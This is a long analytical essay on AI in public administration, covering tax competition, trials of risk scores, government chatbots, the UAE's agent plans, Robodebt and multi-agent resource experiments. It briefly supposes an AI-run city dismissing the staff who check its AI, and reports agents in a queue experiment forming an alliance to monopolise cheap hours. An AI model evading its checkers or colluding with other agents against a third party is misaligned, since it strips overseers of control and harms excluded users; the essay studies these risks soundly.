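Cities that compete for companies can all end up with less tax revenue. Suppose two cities each tax 100 million euros of company profits at 20 percent and collect 20 million. One cuts its rate to 15 percent and attracts half of the other's taxable profits. It now collects 22.5 million, while its neighbour collects 10 million. The neighbour matches the cut, the profits split evenly again, and both collect 15 million.

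The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, describes Tiebout's paper as arguably the main intellectual foundation of the case for tax competition. But Tiebout wrote about residents choosing local services, whereas a company can move its profits abroad on paper without using the other country's schools or roads.

Countries do seem to face this kind of pressure. *The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2018) reports that the average corporate tax rate worldwide fell from 49 percent in 1985 to 24 percent in 2018. Revenue did not fall proportionally, partly because many governments also removed exemptions. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum rate of 15 percent for large multinationals. In 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from the agreement's main rules, so agreements to limit tax competition are possible but hard to keep.

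Safeguards can suffer in the same way. A city that cleans up its air pays the full cost but shares the benefit with its neighbours, so it will tend to do too little. Tech.eu describes plans for new American cities on federal land that could be exempt from the Clean Water Act and from federal laws on tax, wages and workplace safety. An AI-run city under selection pressure might also dismiss the staff who check its AI.

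### More places to fail

Trivedi and colleagues raise, and then answer, the objection that a world of many AI systems has more points of failure. Many systems can race, collude or reach deadlock, and overseers may find one well-designed system easier to check than many they do not understand.

They reply that this compares a good single system with a bad group. Even a single AI would have to deal with people, institutions and other software that adapt to it. If its designers ignored this, the problems would appear only once it was in use, when they are hardest to fix. People also have long experience of managing rivals through regulation and contracts.

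This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a single AI would avoid the problems of dealing with others, but it does not show that ten systems are safer than one. In the ten-city example, the chance that at least one AI system develops a serious flaw is about 65 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single system. That higher risk may be acceptable if the flaw delays benefits in one city and its residents can move, but it is terrible if any flawed AI could start a war or release a dangerous virus.

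Samuel Hammond's forecast for the Foundation for American Innovation ends with such a danger. Engineers in a free city in California have trained an AI on a computer with billions of times the power of all human brains combined. They know it may be dangerous but want to turn it on anyway, and nobody can stop them. Residents of a more careful city would be no safer for having chosen a better government.

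Competition suits services whose failures stay local, such as buses and permits. Cities would still need a government above them to set minimum taxes and safeguards and to forbid experiments that endanger everyone. That government would hold some of the central power that supporters of competition want to avoid. If it handed its decisions to an AI, people could not escape the AI's mistakes by moving to another city.

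## Whether AI has improved public administration so far

AI has sped up some narrow government tasks, such as timing traffic lights and summarising reports. There is much less evidence that it leads to better decisions, and the governments with the boldest plans have published few results that outsiders can check.

The most reliable evidence comes from trials in which officials use the software on a random selection of cases and work as usual on the rest. Independent audits are next best, because the auditor has less to gain from a good result. Official statistics follow consistent rules, but they rarely separate the effect of AI from other changes in the same year. Agencies' own claims about systems they have paid for are the most common evidence and the least reliable.

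### Trials on real cases

Child protection staff must decide which reports of possible danger to a child to investigate. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Tools on Child Protection*, Grimon and Mills (2022) ran a trial in an American county that randomized whether staff saw a computer's estimate of the child's risk. Hospital visits for injuries were roughly 30 percent lower among children whose teams saw the estimate. The teams did not simply follow it, and one possible explanation for the difference is that the estimate left them more time to discuss the other details of each report.

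A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, found that risk scores did not make a judge's bail decisions significantly more accurate (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*). The judge decided whether to release each arrested person on a promise to return or to demand cash bail, and in a random half of the cases saw scores for how likely the person was to miss court or commit another crime. Following the scores alone would have been worse than the judge's decisions, because more people who would have stayed out of trouble would have had to pay bail.

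Senegal's tax authority had inspectors choose half of a year's audits and an algorithm choose the other half. Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025) report in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* that the algorithm's audits were 18 percentage points less likely to take place and uncovered 89 percent less evasion. The inspectors apparently knew things about local firms that were missing from the data, the kind of scattered knowledge Hayek described.

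In all three trials the software only made recommendations, and it worked from a fairly short list of facts. A current AI system could also read a caseworker's notes or a firm's invoices, so the trials may underestimate what is possible now. But the same approach, giving an official a risk score, helped in one trial, made no clear difference in another and did badly in the third. A government cannot know which result it will get from such a system until it has tried it on its own cases.

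### AI assistants for civil servants

Governments have tested chat assistants on far more officials, but with weaker comparisons. In late 2024 the British government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant that drafts and summarises documents, for three months. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2025) reported an average saving of 26 minutes a day.

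That figure comes from the civil servants' own estimates, and people can be bad at judging whether AI makes them faster. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI*, the American research organisation METR (2025) timed experienced programmers at work. They took 19 percent longer when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown may well have disappeared, but the programmers' misjudgement is still a reason to time the work instead of relying on estimates.

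Britain's Department for Business and Trade also looked at finished work in its 2025 evaluation of Copilot. Staff with Copilot summarised reports faster and better than colleagues without it. They also made slides faster, but the slides were worse, and they analysed spreadsheet data more slowly and less accurately. Only a small number of people did these tasks, so the exact differences are uncertain. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made it more productive.

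Even a real saving of 26 minutes helps the public only if officials use it well. The benefits official with 80 files a day could decide four more cases at her usual six minutes each. If she spread the time over her existing files instead, she would have about 20 extra seconds for each, which is not enough to find a missing report from a physiotherapist.

### Traffic lights

Cities have clearer results for traffic control, because delays are easy to define and measure. In 2012 researchers in Pittsburgh equipped nine junctions with the Surtrac system. The software at each junction detects approaching vehicles, plans the next green lights to keep waiting short, and sends the neighbouring junctions a forecast of the traffic heading their way. It controls the lights without a human operator, though engineers choose its goal. In *Surtrac* (2013), Smith, Barlow and colleagues compared drives along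 the same routes before and after the change, and found that travel times fell by about a quarter and waiting times by about 40 percent.

The system's designers also ran the test, which compared the system with the city's existing signal timings. Updating those timings might have achieved some of the same gain for less money. The test also measured vehicles, and a light that turns green sooner for drivers may make pedestrians wait longer.

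Google's Green Light gives AI a smaller role. It uses driving data to suggest new traffic-light timings, and the city's engineers decide whether to adopt them. Google claims up to 30 percent fewer stops, but that is the figure for the best junctions, and the average is lower.

Traffic control suits automation unusually well because the results appear within minutes and an engineer can restore the old signal timings the same day. By contrast, a family that has wrongly lost its housing benefit may not find out why for months.

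### Audits and official statistics

Outside auditors have found that some governments don't know how well their AI systems work. The Netherlands Court of Audit (2024), in *Focus on AI in central government*, counted 433 AI systems at 70 public bodies. For 35 percent of the systems in use, the responsible body did not know whether the system performed as expected. The Netherlands has examined its algorithms more closely than most countries, partly because of its benefits scandal, so the share elsewhere could well be higher.

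Official statistics are even less useful. They may show how many claims a ministry decides or how long a court takes to decide a case, but a backlog can shrink because the ministry hired staff or fewer people applied. To isolate the effect of AI, a government would have to introduce it in some offices before others and keep comparable records in all of them.

### Abu Dhabi's 2027 target

The most ambitious programmes rely on the weakest kind of evidence, forecasts by the bodies that run them. Abu Dhabi wants to become the world's first "AI-native" government by 2027, with AI in all its digital services. The programme's budget of 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) covers more than 200 AI systems, moving all government computing to a cloud the emirate controls, and a single system for managing the government's resources. The Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement, which runs the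 programme, forecasts that it will add 24 billion dirhams to the economy by 2027 and create more than 5,000 jobs.

Its most visible product is the TAMM app, which has 3.8 million users in an emirate of 4.1 million people and offers more than 1,150 services, according to the Department of Government Enablement (2026). The department says the app resolves 95 percent of requests through AI and has completed more than 1.9 million cases through conversations with its assistant. TAMM's director, Mohamed Al Askar, says it resolves 90 percent of requests within a day and 92.5 percent of users are satisfied.

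These numbers show that people use the app, but they are weak evidence of what AI contributes. The department does not explain what it means for AI to resolve a request. WAM (2026) gives the same 95 percent as the share of requests that TAMM "processes" using AI, which could include a request that software sorts and an official then decides. There is also no figure from before the assistant existed for comparison. WAM's article appeared in late October but repeats the January figures for users, services and completed cases, so those counts may be out of date.

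Al Askar also says that TAMM eliminates more than 36 million customer visits a year, or nearly nine for every resident. The department separately credits a plan to simplify services with 400,000 fewer visits to service centres. The larger figure may be a count of all online transactions, on the assumption that each one replaced a visit. If so, an ordinary website without AI could produce most of the same saving.

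AutoGov is the part of TAMM that most needs checking, because it acts without a new request each time. Apolitical's *TAMM* explains that once users set their preferences, AutoGov can renew their licences and pay their utility bills. The published results don't include the number of renewals, the share that were wrong or the number that officials had to undo, all of which a useful report would give.

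TAMM does have one safeguard against offices improving their numbers by marking unfinished jobs as done. Residents can photograph a broken streetlight and report it through the app, and the office responsible cannot close the report until the resident confirms the repair, Al Askar told Axios (*UAE's big bet on AI*, 2026). This works for streetlights because anyone can see whether the light is on, but a resident is less able to confirm that an assistant calculated a fee correctly.

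The Department of Government Enablement (2026) has given 35,000 government employees Copilot and plans more than 1,000 AI agents. It expects this to make services faster, but so far it has reported the number of licences and not what staff have achieved with them. Britain's mixed experience with Copilot is a reason not to treat the number of licences as a measure of results.

### Half the federal government in two years

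The UAE's federal government aims to move half of its work to AI agents by April 2028. In Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the prime minister says that ministers and directors general will be judged partly by how fast they make the change. This gives ministers a reason to convert easy services first and to call ordinary software an agent. The government also promises to continuously assess performance and phase the rollout accordingly, so it may be collecting better evidence than it has published.

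Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat* (2026) describes fairly modest jobs for the first four agents, launched in May. The procurement agent helps purchasing teams work faster. The tax-auditing agent helps verify data and review tax files. The "customer happiness" agent finds information for staff who answer the public, and the technical support agent manages IT services and helps technicians fix problems. The first three appear to inform or recommend, while the last may also take some routine steps alone. All four fall well short of the prime minister's description of AI that can "run an independent series of actions without human intervention".

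WAM reports that in November the Cabinet added more targets, which include cutting the time government operations take by at least half and improving the quality and accuracy of their outputs by 90 percent. The second target is hard to interpret. If 95 percent of decisions are correct today, accuracy cannot rise by 90 percent without exceeding 100 percent. The government may mean 90 percent fewer errors, which in this example would leave 0.5 percent of decisions wrong, but nobody can check this without knowing the current error rate.

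*UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that an assistant called Mira should open in March 2027 to everyone who uses federal services, and that 17 technology partners have joined a shared platform for government agents. The government also plans to train 80,000 federal employees. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* lists the programme's first phase as services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. That list covers nearly everyone but gives little idea of how hard the chosen services are.

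Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of a finance company in the UAE, says in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that the government can reach its 50 percent target if it counts services in which AI only assists. He thinks problems of trust and accountability still hold back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

Dubai's electricity and water authority announced that it had turned 16 of its 21 services, or 76 percent, into "AI-enhanced, autonomous services" in less than 90 days. But 13 of the 16 rely on the same payment reconciliation framework, so a large part of the increase may come from a single back-end improvement, though that could still be worth having. The count also gives equal weight to a service that customers use a million times a year and one that they use a hundred times.

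The UAE Ministry of Finance uses generative AI in its call centre and reports outcomes. The centre resolved 97.11 percent of enquiries at first contact in the first half of 2026, against a target of 90 percent, according to the ministry's *Ministry of Finance integrates generative AI into call centre*. Customer happiness was 95.43 percent, also against a target of 90. Beating these targets doesn't prove that AI improved the service, because the centre may have performed just as well before using it.

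### Outside checks on the UAE

Little of this has been independently tested. Apolitical, a learning platform for public servants, describes TAMM's results as government-reported. Axios based its account of the app largely on two long interviews with Al Askar. In 2025, TAMM won an e-government prize backed by the United Nations, but a global vote decided the winner, so the prize is better evidence of popularity than of accuracy.

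Residents of Dubai and Abu Dhabi seem fairly content with their online government services. The business school IMD ranks cities by asking residents about local services, and it surveyed about 400 people in each city (IMD, 2026). Middle East AI News' *Dubai, Abu Dhabi top Arab cities in IMD Smart City Index* reports that trust in online government services reached 95.7 percent in Dubai and 89 percent in Abu Dhabi. But between IMD's 2025 and 2026 rankings, Dubai fell from fourth place to sixth and Abu Dhabi from fifth to tenth. A few hundred answers per city can't show that AI caused either the trust or the fall, and other cities may simply have improved.

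The UN ranked the UAE 11th for digital government in 2024, up from 13th two years earlier. Over the same period, the UAE fell from 18th to 37th in online participation because other countries overtook it while its score hardly changed. Both rankings predate the two AI plans, so they can serve as a baseline for judging whether the plans improve services and whether they give residents more say.

The nearest thing to a technical test, *UAE GovTrust* (Mihajlovic, 2026), covers only a small part of the problem. It examined how well software finds the right information about public services in English and Arabic. Limiting the search to the relevant scope helped, but the software also had routing failures. Mihajlovic works for an Abu Dhabi company and ran the study independently of any public authority. He used invented questions and summaries, which AI helped him write, so the test cannot show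 how often TAMM or any other live service makes such mistakes.

AutoGov has also had no known scandals, but this is weak evidence that it works well. Niu warns that advanced digital administrations may hide their failures. This is hard to dismiss in the UAE, where, according to Axios, an all-powerful royal family controls both government and business.

### South Korea's pilots

It is too early to judge South Korea's newest services or Albania's Diella, which is unfinished. Since 9 March 2026, Koreans have been able to use an assistant in the Naver or KakaoTalk app to request official certificates and book public sports facilities or meeting rooms, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of the Interior and Safety Launches Pilot Service* (2026). For example, someone who needs a copy of their resident registration for a bank can type a request, prove their identity once and receive the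 document. Kakao's assistant uses the company's own AI model and a separate safety system (Kakao, 2026). KIDI's *New Tech 트렌드* (2026) lists a related pilot that lets people find services through conversation on Government24, the government's main portal.

These assistants carry out routine requests that need almost no judgement, because a person either is registered at an address or is not. The first announcements describe convenience but don't include error rates, which matter even for simple certificates. In April 2024 Government24 wrongly issued 1,233 documents, some of which contained other people's information, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of the Interior and Safety*. The ministry blamed programmers' mistakes, not AI, but it did publish a count. A similar count for the new assistants would be more useful than a satisfaction score.

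In July 2026 South Korea also gave all its civil servants a trial version of an AI legal assistant, which officials had built in about a month. It searches legal materials and drafts answers. The law firm Shin & Kim (2026) notes that officials may use these answers as material for their review but not as a final legal judgement.

The country's flood warnings have a longer record. The OECD's *Leveraging AI for government transformation* describes a network that predicts river levels from more than 670 observation stations and alerts drivers through their navigation apps. It has expanded from 75 to 223 monitoring points, including some on small streams. This is an improvement for people who live beside those streams, but a full assessment would also need the numbers of missed floods and false alarms. Public registers of government AI, which the OECD considers important for maintaining trust,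 would be a natural place to publish these numbers.

### Virginia's savings

American supporters of AI administration often cite Virginia. The business news site PYMNTS reports that the state used AI agents to scan its regulations, cut permit processing time by nearly 80 percent and found more than $1.4 billion in annual savings. The agents point out rules that contradict each other or go further than the law requires, and people decide what to repeal.

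Most of the savings seem to have come before the AI. Virginia began a campaign to cut regulation in 2022, and when Governor Glenn Youngkin ordered the AI review in July 2025, his office said the campaign was already saving citizens more than $1.2 billion a year. The AI therefore contributed at most about $0.2 billion of the $1.4 billion total, and some of that may have come from rules that officials were still cutting by hand. The total is also mainly an estimate of what people and companies save under lighter rules, so it does not mean that the state costs $1.4 billion less to run.

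The same question applies to the permit figure. Virginia had already introduced an online tracker that shows applicants where their file is and whether it is late. Making delays visible can speed up an office without any AI. Virginia may well have improved its administration, and AI may have helped, but the headline credits AI with work that people did over several years.

### Amsterdam's fraud model

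*Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes how the city tried hard to avoid the mistakes of earlier welfare algorithms. Its Smart Check model was meant to flag welfare applications that might contain errors or fraud. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and whether they had applied before, and left out nationality and gender. It could only recommend an investigation, which staff would then carry out.

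The first version still wrongly flagged immigrants more often than Dutch applicants. Other facts can stand in for nationality, for example if immigrants are more likely to have a certain pattern of addresses or past claims. The city reweighted the training data to correct this, and the difference largely disappeared in tests.

In 2023 Amsterdam tried the model on real applications for three months. The model was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often. It also flagged more applicants than caseworkers did, but was no better at finding those who deserved an investigation. The city abandoned it after spending about 500,000 euros.

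Amsterdam's trial was a success because the city learned in three months that the model didn't work and stopped using it. Few of the governments that report good results have run such a trial. Amsterdam also found that a model can pass tests on old cases and fail on new ones, so a supplier's accuracy figure can't replace a trial.

### New York's business chatbot

In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to tell business owners about the city's rules. The chatbot only gave information, the lowest level of delegation. Five months later, Colin Lecher of The Markup reported in *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) that it was telling users that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, employers could take a share of their workers' tips, and shops could refuse cash. All three are illegal in New York.

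The journalists chose their questions to find mistakes, so their results do not show the chatbot's overall error rate. But a landlord or restaurant owner might ordinarily ask the same questions. When ten of The Markup's staff separately asked about housing vouchers, all ten got the same wrong answer. The city added warnings and kept the chatbot running. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would shut it down.

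Software that only provides information can still cause harm. A landlord who believed this chatbot could have broken the law by rejecting a tenant, and the tenant might never have learned why.

### How averaging created false debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme did far more damage with much simpler technology. It began in 2015, years before today's chatbots, and was meant to find people who had received too much welfare because they had under-reported their earnings. The government divided the annual income in each person's tax records into equal fortnightly amounts and compared these with what the person had reported each fortnight.

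Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a total for a longer period. The scheme divided that total evenly over the fortnights. This works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but it can create a large false debt for anyone else.

Suppose a shop worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims no benefits. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the second half and receives the full benefit of A$550 a fortnight. Under simplified rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight.

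| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What she received in benefits | A$0 | A$550 |
| Her earnings according to the average | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on average earnings | No claim | A$100 |
| False overpayment | None | A$450 |

Her income for the year was A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. At that income, her benefit should have been A$450 lower each fortnight, so she appears to owe A$5,850 over 13 fortnights. She reported her earnings correctly and owes nothing, but with the 10 percent fee the government could add, her bill would come to A$6,435.

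She could disprove the debt with old payslips, but some people had to find payslips from more than five years earlier. If they did not, the government used their average income. Officials used to check these decisions, but the government let software make them alone and required the person in debt to prove the software wrong.

Australia's automated Robodebt scheme increased the number of welfare cases checked from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaged income was unlawful, and the following year it agreed to refund A$721 million for 470,000 debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that the scheme had cost about A$565 million more than it saved, and it heard from families who linked the debts to suicides.

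An outside audit had failed to stop the scheme. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined it in 2017 and criticised how it treated people, but did not say that averaging was unlawful. The royal commission later found that officials had misled him, which shows that an audit's reliability depends on the information the agency provides.

A modern AI system would probably detect that the shop worker's income was uneven if it had her payslips. But Robodebt failed because ministers and senior officials chose a bad rule and kept it despite warnings, and a more capable system could have applied the same rule just as fast.

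### Five thousand scattered errors or two thousand concentrated ones

Robodebt's mistakes fell mainly on people with irregular earnings, such as casual workers and students. These errors were correlated, meaning they tended to occur together in the same kinds of cases. Officials also make correlated errors, especially when they share a prejudice or a misleading manual, but shared software is more prone to them.

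This makes it hard to compare a person and a machine by their error rates alone. Suppose a benefits office decides 100,000 cases a year, including 4,000 from households with irregular incomes. Its officials get 5 percent of cases wrong, with the errors spread evenly. Software would get only 2 percent wrong, but all its errors would be in cases from those households.

| | Officials decide everything | Software decides everything | Officials decide irregular incomes, software the rest |
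|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong decisions | 5,000 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Wrong among 4,000 irregular incomes | 200 (5%) | 2,000 (50%) | 200 (5%) |
| Wrong among 96,000 other households | 4,800 (5%) | 0 | 0 |

Replacing the officials with software would prevent 3,000 wrong decisions and leave 96 percent of households better off. It would also raise the risk of a wrong decision for households with irregular incomes from one in 20 to one in two. Someone who cares only about the total number of errors should choose the software, but a person who thinks the state owes each household a reasonable chance of a correct decision could refuse it.

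The difference grows if the office reviews the same households every year. If errors are scattered, the chance that officials wrong a particular household five years in a row is about one in 3 million. The software could wrong the same 2,000 households every year, because nothing about their cases has changed. A family can often get through one missed payment by borrowing from relatives, but it could lose its home after five years of missed payments.

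An auditor might not notice that the software's errors are concentrated in one type of household. If she checked 500 random cases, she would expect to find 25 errors by the officials and ten by the software, and she might recommend the software. She would have to sort her sample by type of household to see that all ten of the software's errors came from about 20 households with irregular incomes.

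Once she knew that, the office could choose the third column and send cases with irregular incomes to officials. It would make only 200 errors, fewer than either officials or software would make alone. Correlated errors are easier to fix than scattered ones in this respect, because one discovery can prevent 2,000 mistakes. But real cases are not labelled as the kind the software handles badly, and half of the affected households would still get correct decisions. The office would have to look for the pattern before it let the software decide alone, and a minister whom the prime minister judges by speed has little reason to wait for that.

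## How AI agents behave when resources are scarce

AI agents that share a resource can overload it by acting alike. If the agents of ten city departments each figure out that their shared cloud servers are usually less busy at noon, they may all send their jobs then.

In 1994, the economist Brian Arthur described the human version of this problem using El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico, that was pleasant only when it wasn't crowded. People had to decide whether to go without knowing what the others would do. If everyone forecast a quiet night, everyone went and the forecast was wrong. Researchers now put AI agents in this game and in others about fishing, pricing and nuclear weapons. These experiments come closest to directly testing the theory that AI agents can harm people by competing, though most use small groups, simple rules and outdated models.

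### Seven agents and up to six places

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, gave seven agents repeated chances to use a resource that could serve between one and six of them at once. The agents represented devices such as hospital monitors that share a wireless channel or electric cars that share charging points. They ran on six small language models, one of which was used twice. The resource was overloaded whenever more agents tried to use it than it could serve.

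Each round had four steps:

1. Every agent's model received a list of digits showing how many agents had tried in recent rounds, and predicted the next digit.
2. The experiment's software added up the probabilities of all the digits that would fit within the capacity. This gave the model's estimate of the chance that the next round would not be crowded. The agents themselves never saw the capacity.
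3. A number between 0 and 1, the agent's disposition *p*, determined how far the agent followed that estimate or did the opposite.
4. A weighted coin flip decided whether the agent tried.

An agent with disposition *p* tried with probability *p* × estimate + (1 − *p*) × (1 − estimate), where the estimate was a model's predicted chance of an uncrowded round. When that estimate was 30 percent, an agent with a disposition of 1 tried 30 percent of the time and one with a disposition of 0 tried 70 percent. An agent gained a point if it tried when there was room or held back during an overload, and otherwise lost a point.

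Johnson compared five levels of sophistication. He calculated the results for the first two and ran the other three, with 20 random starting points and 500 rounds for each capacity.

| Level | What the agents had |
|---|---|
| 1 | Independent coin flips |
| 2 | Identical models that adjusted their dispositions with experience |
| 3 | Different models with fixed dispositions |
| 4 | Different models that adjusted their dispositions |
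| 5 | The same as level 4, plus groups that agents could join and leave |

The first level is the baseline. When there are two places, each of the seven agents tries with probability 2/7, so two agents try on average. The chance that nobody tries is (5/7)^7, or about 9.5 percent. The chance that exactly one tries is about 26.6 percent, and the chance that exactly two try is about 31.9 percent. These add up to about 68 percent. In the other 32 percent or so of rounds, more than two agents try and the resource overloads.

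With fewer than four places, these coin flips caused the fewest overloads and the identical learning models at level 2 caused the most, though levels 4 and 5 also did badly. When there was only one place, level 5 overloaded it in 91.5 percent of rounds, while coin flips would have done so in about 26 percent. With four or more places, levels 4 and 5 did best, and their overloads nearly disappeared once there were places for more than 60 percent of the agents. Levels 4 and 5 overtook coin flips when there were about half as many places as agents, and Johnson found the same crossover with 11 and 15 agents.

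The sizes of the groups explain much of this. At level 5 the agents usually formed two opposing groups of three, with one loner, and the members of a group tended to make the same choice. A group of three moving together overloads two places, but four places can hold both the group and the loner. Without groups, all seven agents could try to take the places at once, which would be worse. Adding groups therefore cut overloads by about 12 percentage points when there were two places, but slightly increased them when places were plentiful.

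Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should give the cars identical cheap software, and that with five stations it should invest in varied models that learn. This advice goes further than his experiment supports. He set the probability for the level 1 coins to 2/7, which requires knowing both the number of places and the number of agents. The agents at the other levels were given neither number, although the software used the capacity to interpret their forecasts. The comparison therefore partly shows that knowing the capacity helps. A charging network with both numbers could also prevent overloads by giving each driver a booking.

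He also reports that some agents do well while the system fails. When the resource had one place, the level 5 agents that followed their models' forecasts won 84 percent of rounds. But only agents that hold back can win an overloaded round, so these agents must have won at least 76 percent of all rounds without using the resource. A hospital monitor that won by staying silent during an overload would still not have sent its alert.

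The models in this experiment are tiny by current standards, with between 124 million and 410 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. They only continued a list of digits and did not reason about the situation. Johnson's code created the groups, and he leaves open whether agents would form groups without it.

### The same game with commercial models

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) used models that can read instructions. In 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds, three or four agents competed for one or two places without being able to communicate. Their prompt included the number of players, the capacity and the recent attendance, along with an instruction to win as many points as possible.

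An overload occurs when more than two of four agents try to take two available places. If each agent decided by flipping a coin, this would happen 31.25 percent of the time. Small commercial models caused overloads in 53.8 percent of rounds, and large ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did so in 72.5 percent.

Mori and Johnson think agents with similar training spot the same pattern, such as two quiet nights in a row, and act on it together. If any two agents' choices have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of total demand is 1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ* times as large as with independent agents, where *N* is the number of agents. With four agents and a correlation of 0.5, it is two and a half times as large.

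Similarity cannot fully explain the overloads, because the large models also requested too many places. With two places available, an overload requires requests from at least three agents. If the agents had together requested an average of two places per round, at most two thirds of rounds could have been overloaded, however similarly the agents behaved. The large models overloaded 72.5 percent of rounds, so they must have requested more than two places per round on average.

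The 72.5 percent figure is uncertain for two other reasons. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that model size may not explain the gap between large and small models, because the runs also differed in the agents' personalities and in how much randomness the researchers added. The figure is also hard to reconcile with another of their results. If 72.5 percent of rounds were overloaded, the average agent took part in an overload in at least 54 percent of rounds. Yet Mori and Johnson place 19 of the 20 agents from their four-agent experiments with large models in a category whose members took part in overloads in only 21 percent of rounds on average. Unless the two figures describe different runs, one of them needs correcting.

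One sentence in the prompt seems to have mattered more than the size of the model. With three agents and one place, agents described in the prompt as cautious caused overloads in 25 percent of rounds, about the same as coin flips, while agents described as optimistic caused them in 89 percent.

The scoring also affected the number of overloads. With three agents and one place, the group wins the most points if each agent goes half the time, which causes an overload in 50 percent of rounds. An agent that did exactly what the prompt asked could therefore cause far more overloads than the coin flips, whose odds the researchers had set to match the capacity.

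Some cautious agents held back so often that their longest wait for a place averaged 73.5 rounds, and three of them got nothing in 100 rounds. If this happened on a city's shared cloud, operators in the control room would see no overload even though one department had no computing power.

Agents that can talk to each other may still overcrowd a shared space. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put 20 agents based on GPT-4o on a grid with a bar in the middle and let them talk to their neighbours. The bar became uncomfortable once it held 12 agents. Over ten runs, the number inside settled slightly above that limit. Some agents did respond to the crowd, and one left to make room for others, but fewer left around the time hashtags such as "#positivity" began to spread. The agents had no task and no points to lose, so the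 experiment is better evidence of their sociability than of how they compete.

Neither of Johnson's studies can show how a government would manage scarce computing power, because a government can publish how much capacity it has, measure each department's use, charge for it and put jobs in a queue. The studies fit better where nobody has time to do these things, as when several self-driving cars reach a junction, or where nobody has the authority, as on a river between two countries.

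### Five agents on one server

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a resource that loses capacity when they ask for too much. Five agents that produced images, text, video, code and speech shared a server with 20 units of computing power, and each could ask for between 2 and 8. If the total stayed within 20, every agent got what it asked for. If the total was higher, each got its request × (20 / total requests)².

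| Requests | Total requested | What the agents receive | Units lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each asks for 4 | 20 | 4 each | 0 |
| One asks for 8, the others for 4 | 24 | About 5.6 for the first, 2.8 for each of the others | About 3.3 |
| Each asks for 8 | 40 | 2 each | 10 |

Under this rule, an agent always gains by asking for more. If the other four agents ask for 8, an agent that asks for 4 gets only about 1.2 units, but it would get 2 if it also asked for 8. Yet when all five ask for 8, each gets half of what it would have had if they had all asked for 4.

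Huang and colleagues tried three prompts. The first prioritized the quality of each agent's own work over avoiding overload, the second reversed that order, and the third gave both goals without ranking them. The last two led to less waste than the first, but none of the prompts prevented overload, even though the agents received a report after every round on how much capacity they had lost. Some agents never reduced their requests and relied on the others to do so.

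Changing the server's rule would probably work better than changing the prompt. If the server limited every agent to 4 units, overload would be impossible, however much the agents requested. If it divided the 20 units in proportion to the requests, without squaring them, no capacity would go to waste, though an agent that asked for 8 while the others asked for 4 would still get twice as much as each of them. The experiment tested neither rule, but their effects follow from simple arithmetic, and a city could adopt either for its own cloud. The drawback of a fixed limit is that the video agent may need more capacity than the text agent.

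In another of their experiments, three agents, A, B and C, queued for one processor. Each had a job with a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage, but there were only 20 cheap hours, enough for two of the jobs. After finishing a stage, an agent could "guarantee" another, moving it to the front of the queue. When this was free, A tended to promote C, and C often returned the favour. Together they used up the cheap hours and finished their jobs, while B failed. In one log, C explained its choice as a way to "solidify a powerful alliance".

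When a guarantee cost $80, the alliance broke up after A and C had promoted each other once, and Huang and colleagues counted fewer cases of monopoly. But the fee also seems to have left one job finished instead of two. A finished its job, while C completed only the first stage of its own. B could not start because only four cheap hours then remained, which was too few, and it could not afford the expensive ones.

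Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos (2026) model a more flexible charge in *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design*. The bar raises its prices when it expects a crowd and offers discounts when it expects to be empty, while customers learn how it behaves. A city might price electricity in a similar way, but the model is theoretical. The bar also maximises its long-run profit, and a public supplier would need a different goal to avoid pricing out its poorest customers.

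### A lake that can run out of fish

Unlike an overloaded server, an overfished lake may not recover when demand falls. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a test in which agents share a resource that they can permanently deplete. Five agents fish a lake that starts with 100 tons of fish, the most it can hold. Each month they decide how much to catch and then discuss the result. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit, but if fewer than five tons remain, the stock collapses.

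The agents can safely catch 50 tons a month, or 10 each, because the 50 tons they leave will grow back to 100. Over 12 months, that gives each agent 120 tons. If each takes 12 tons a month instead, 40 tons remain after the first month and grow to 80. After the second month, 20 tons remain and grow to 40, and in the third month the agents catch the remaining 40 tons. Each has then caught 32 tons, little more than a quarter of the 120 it could have had.

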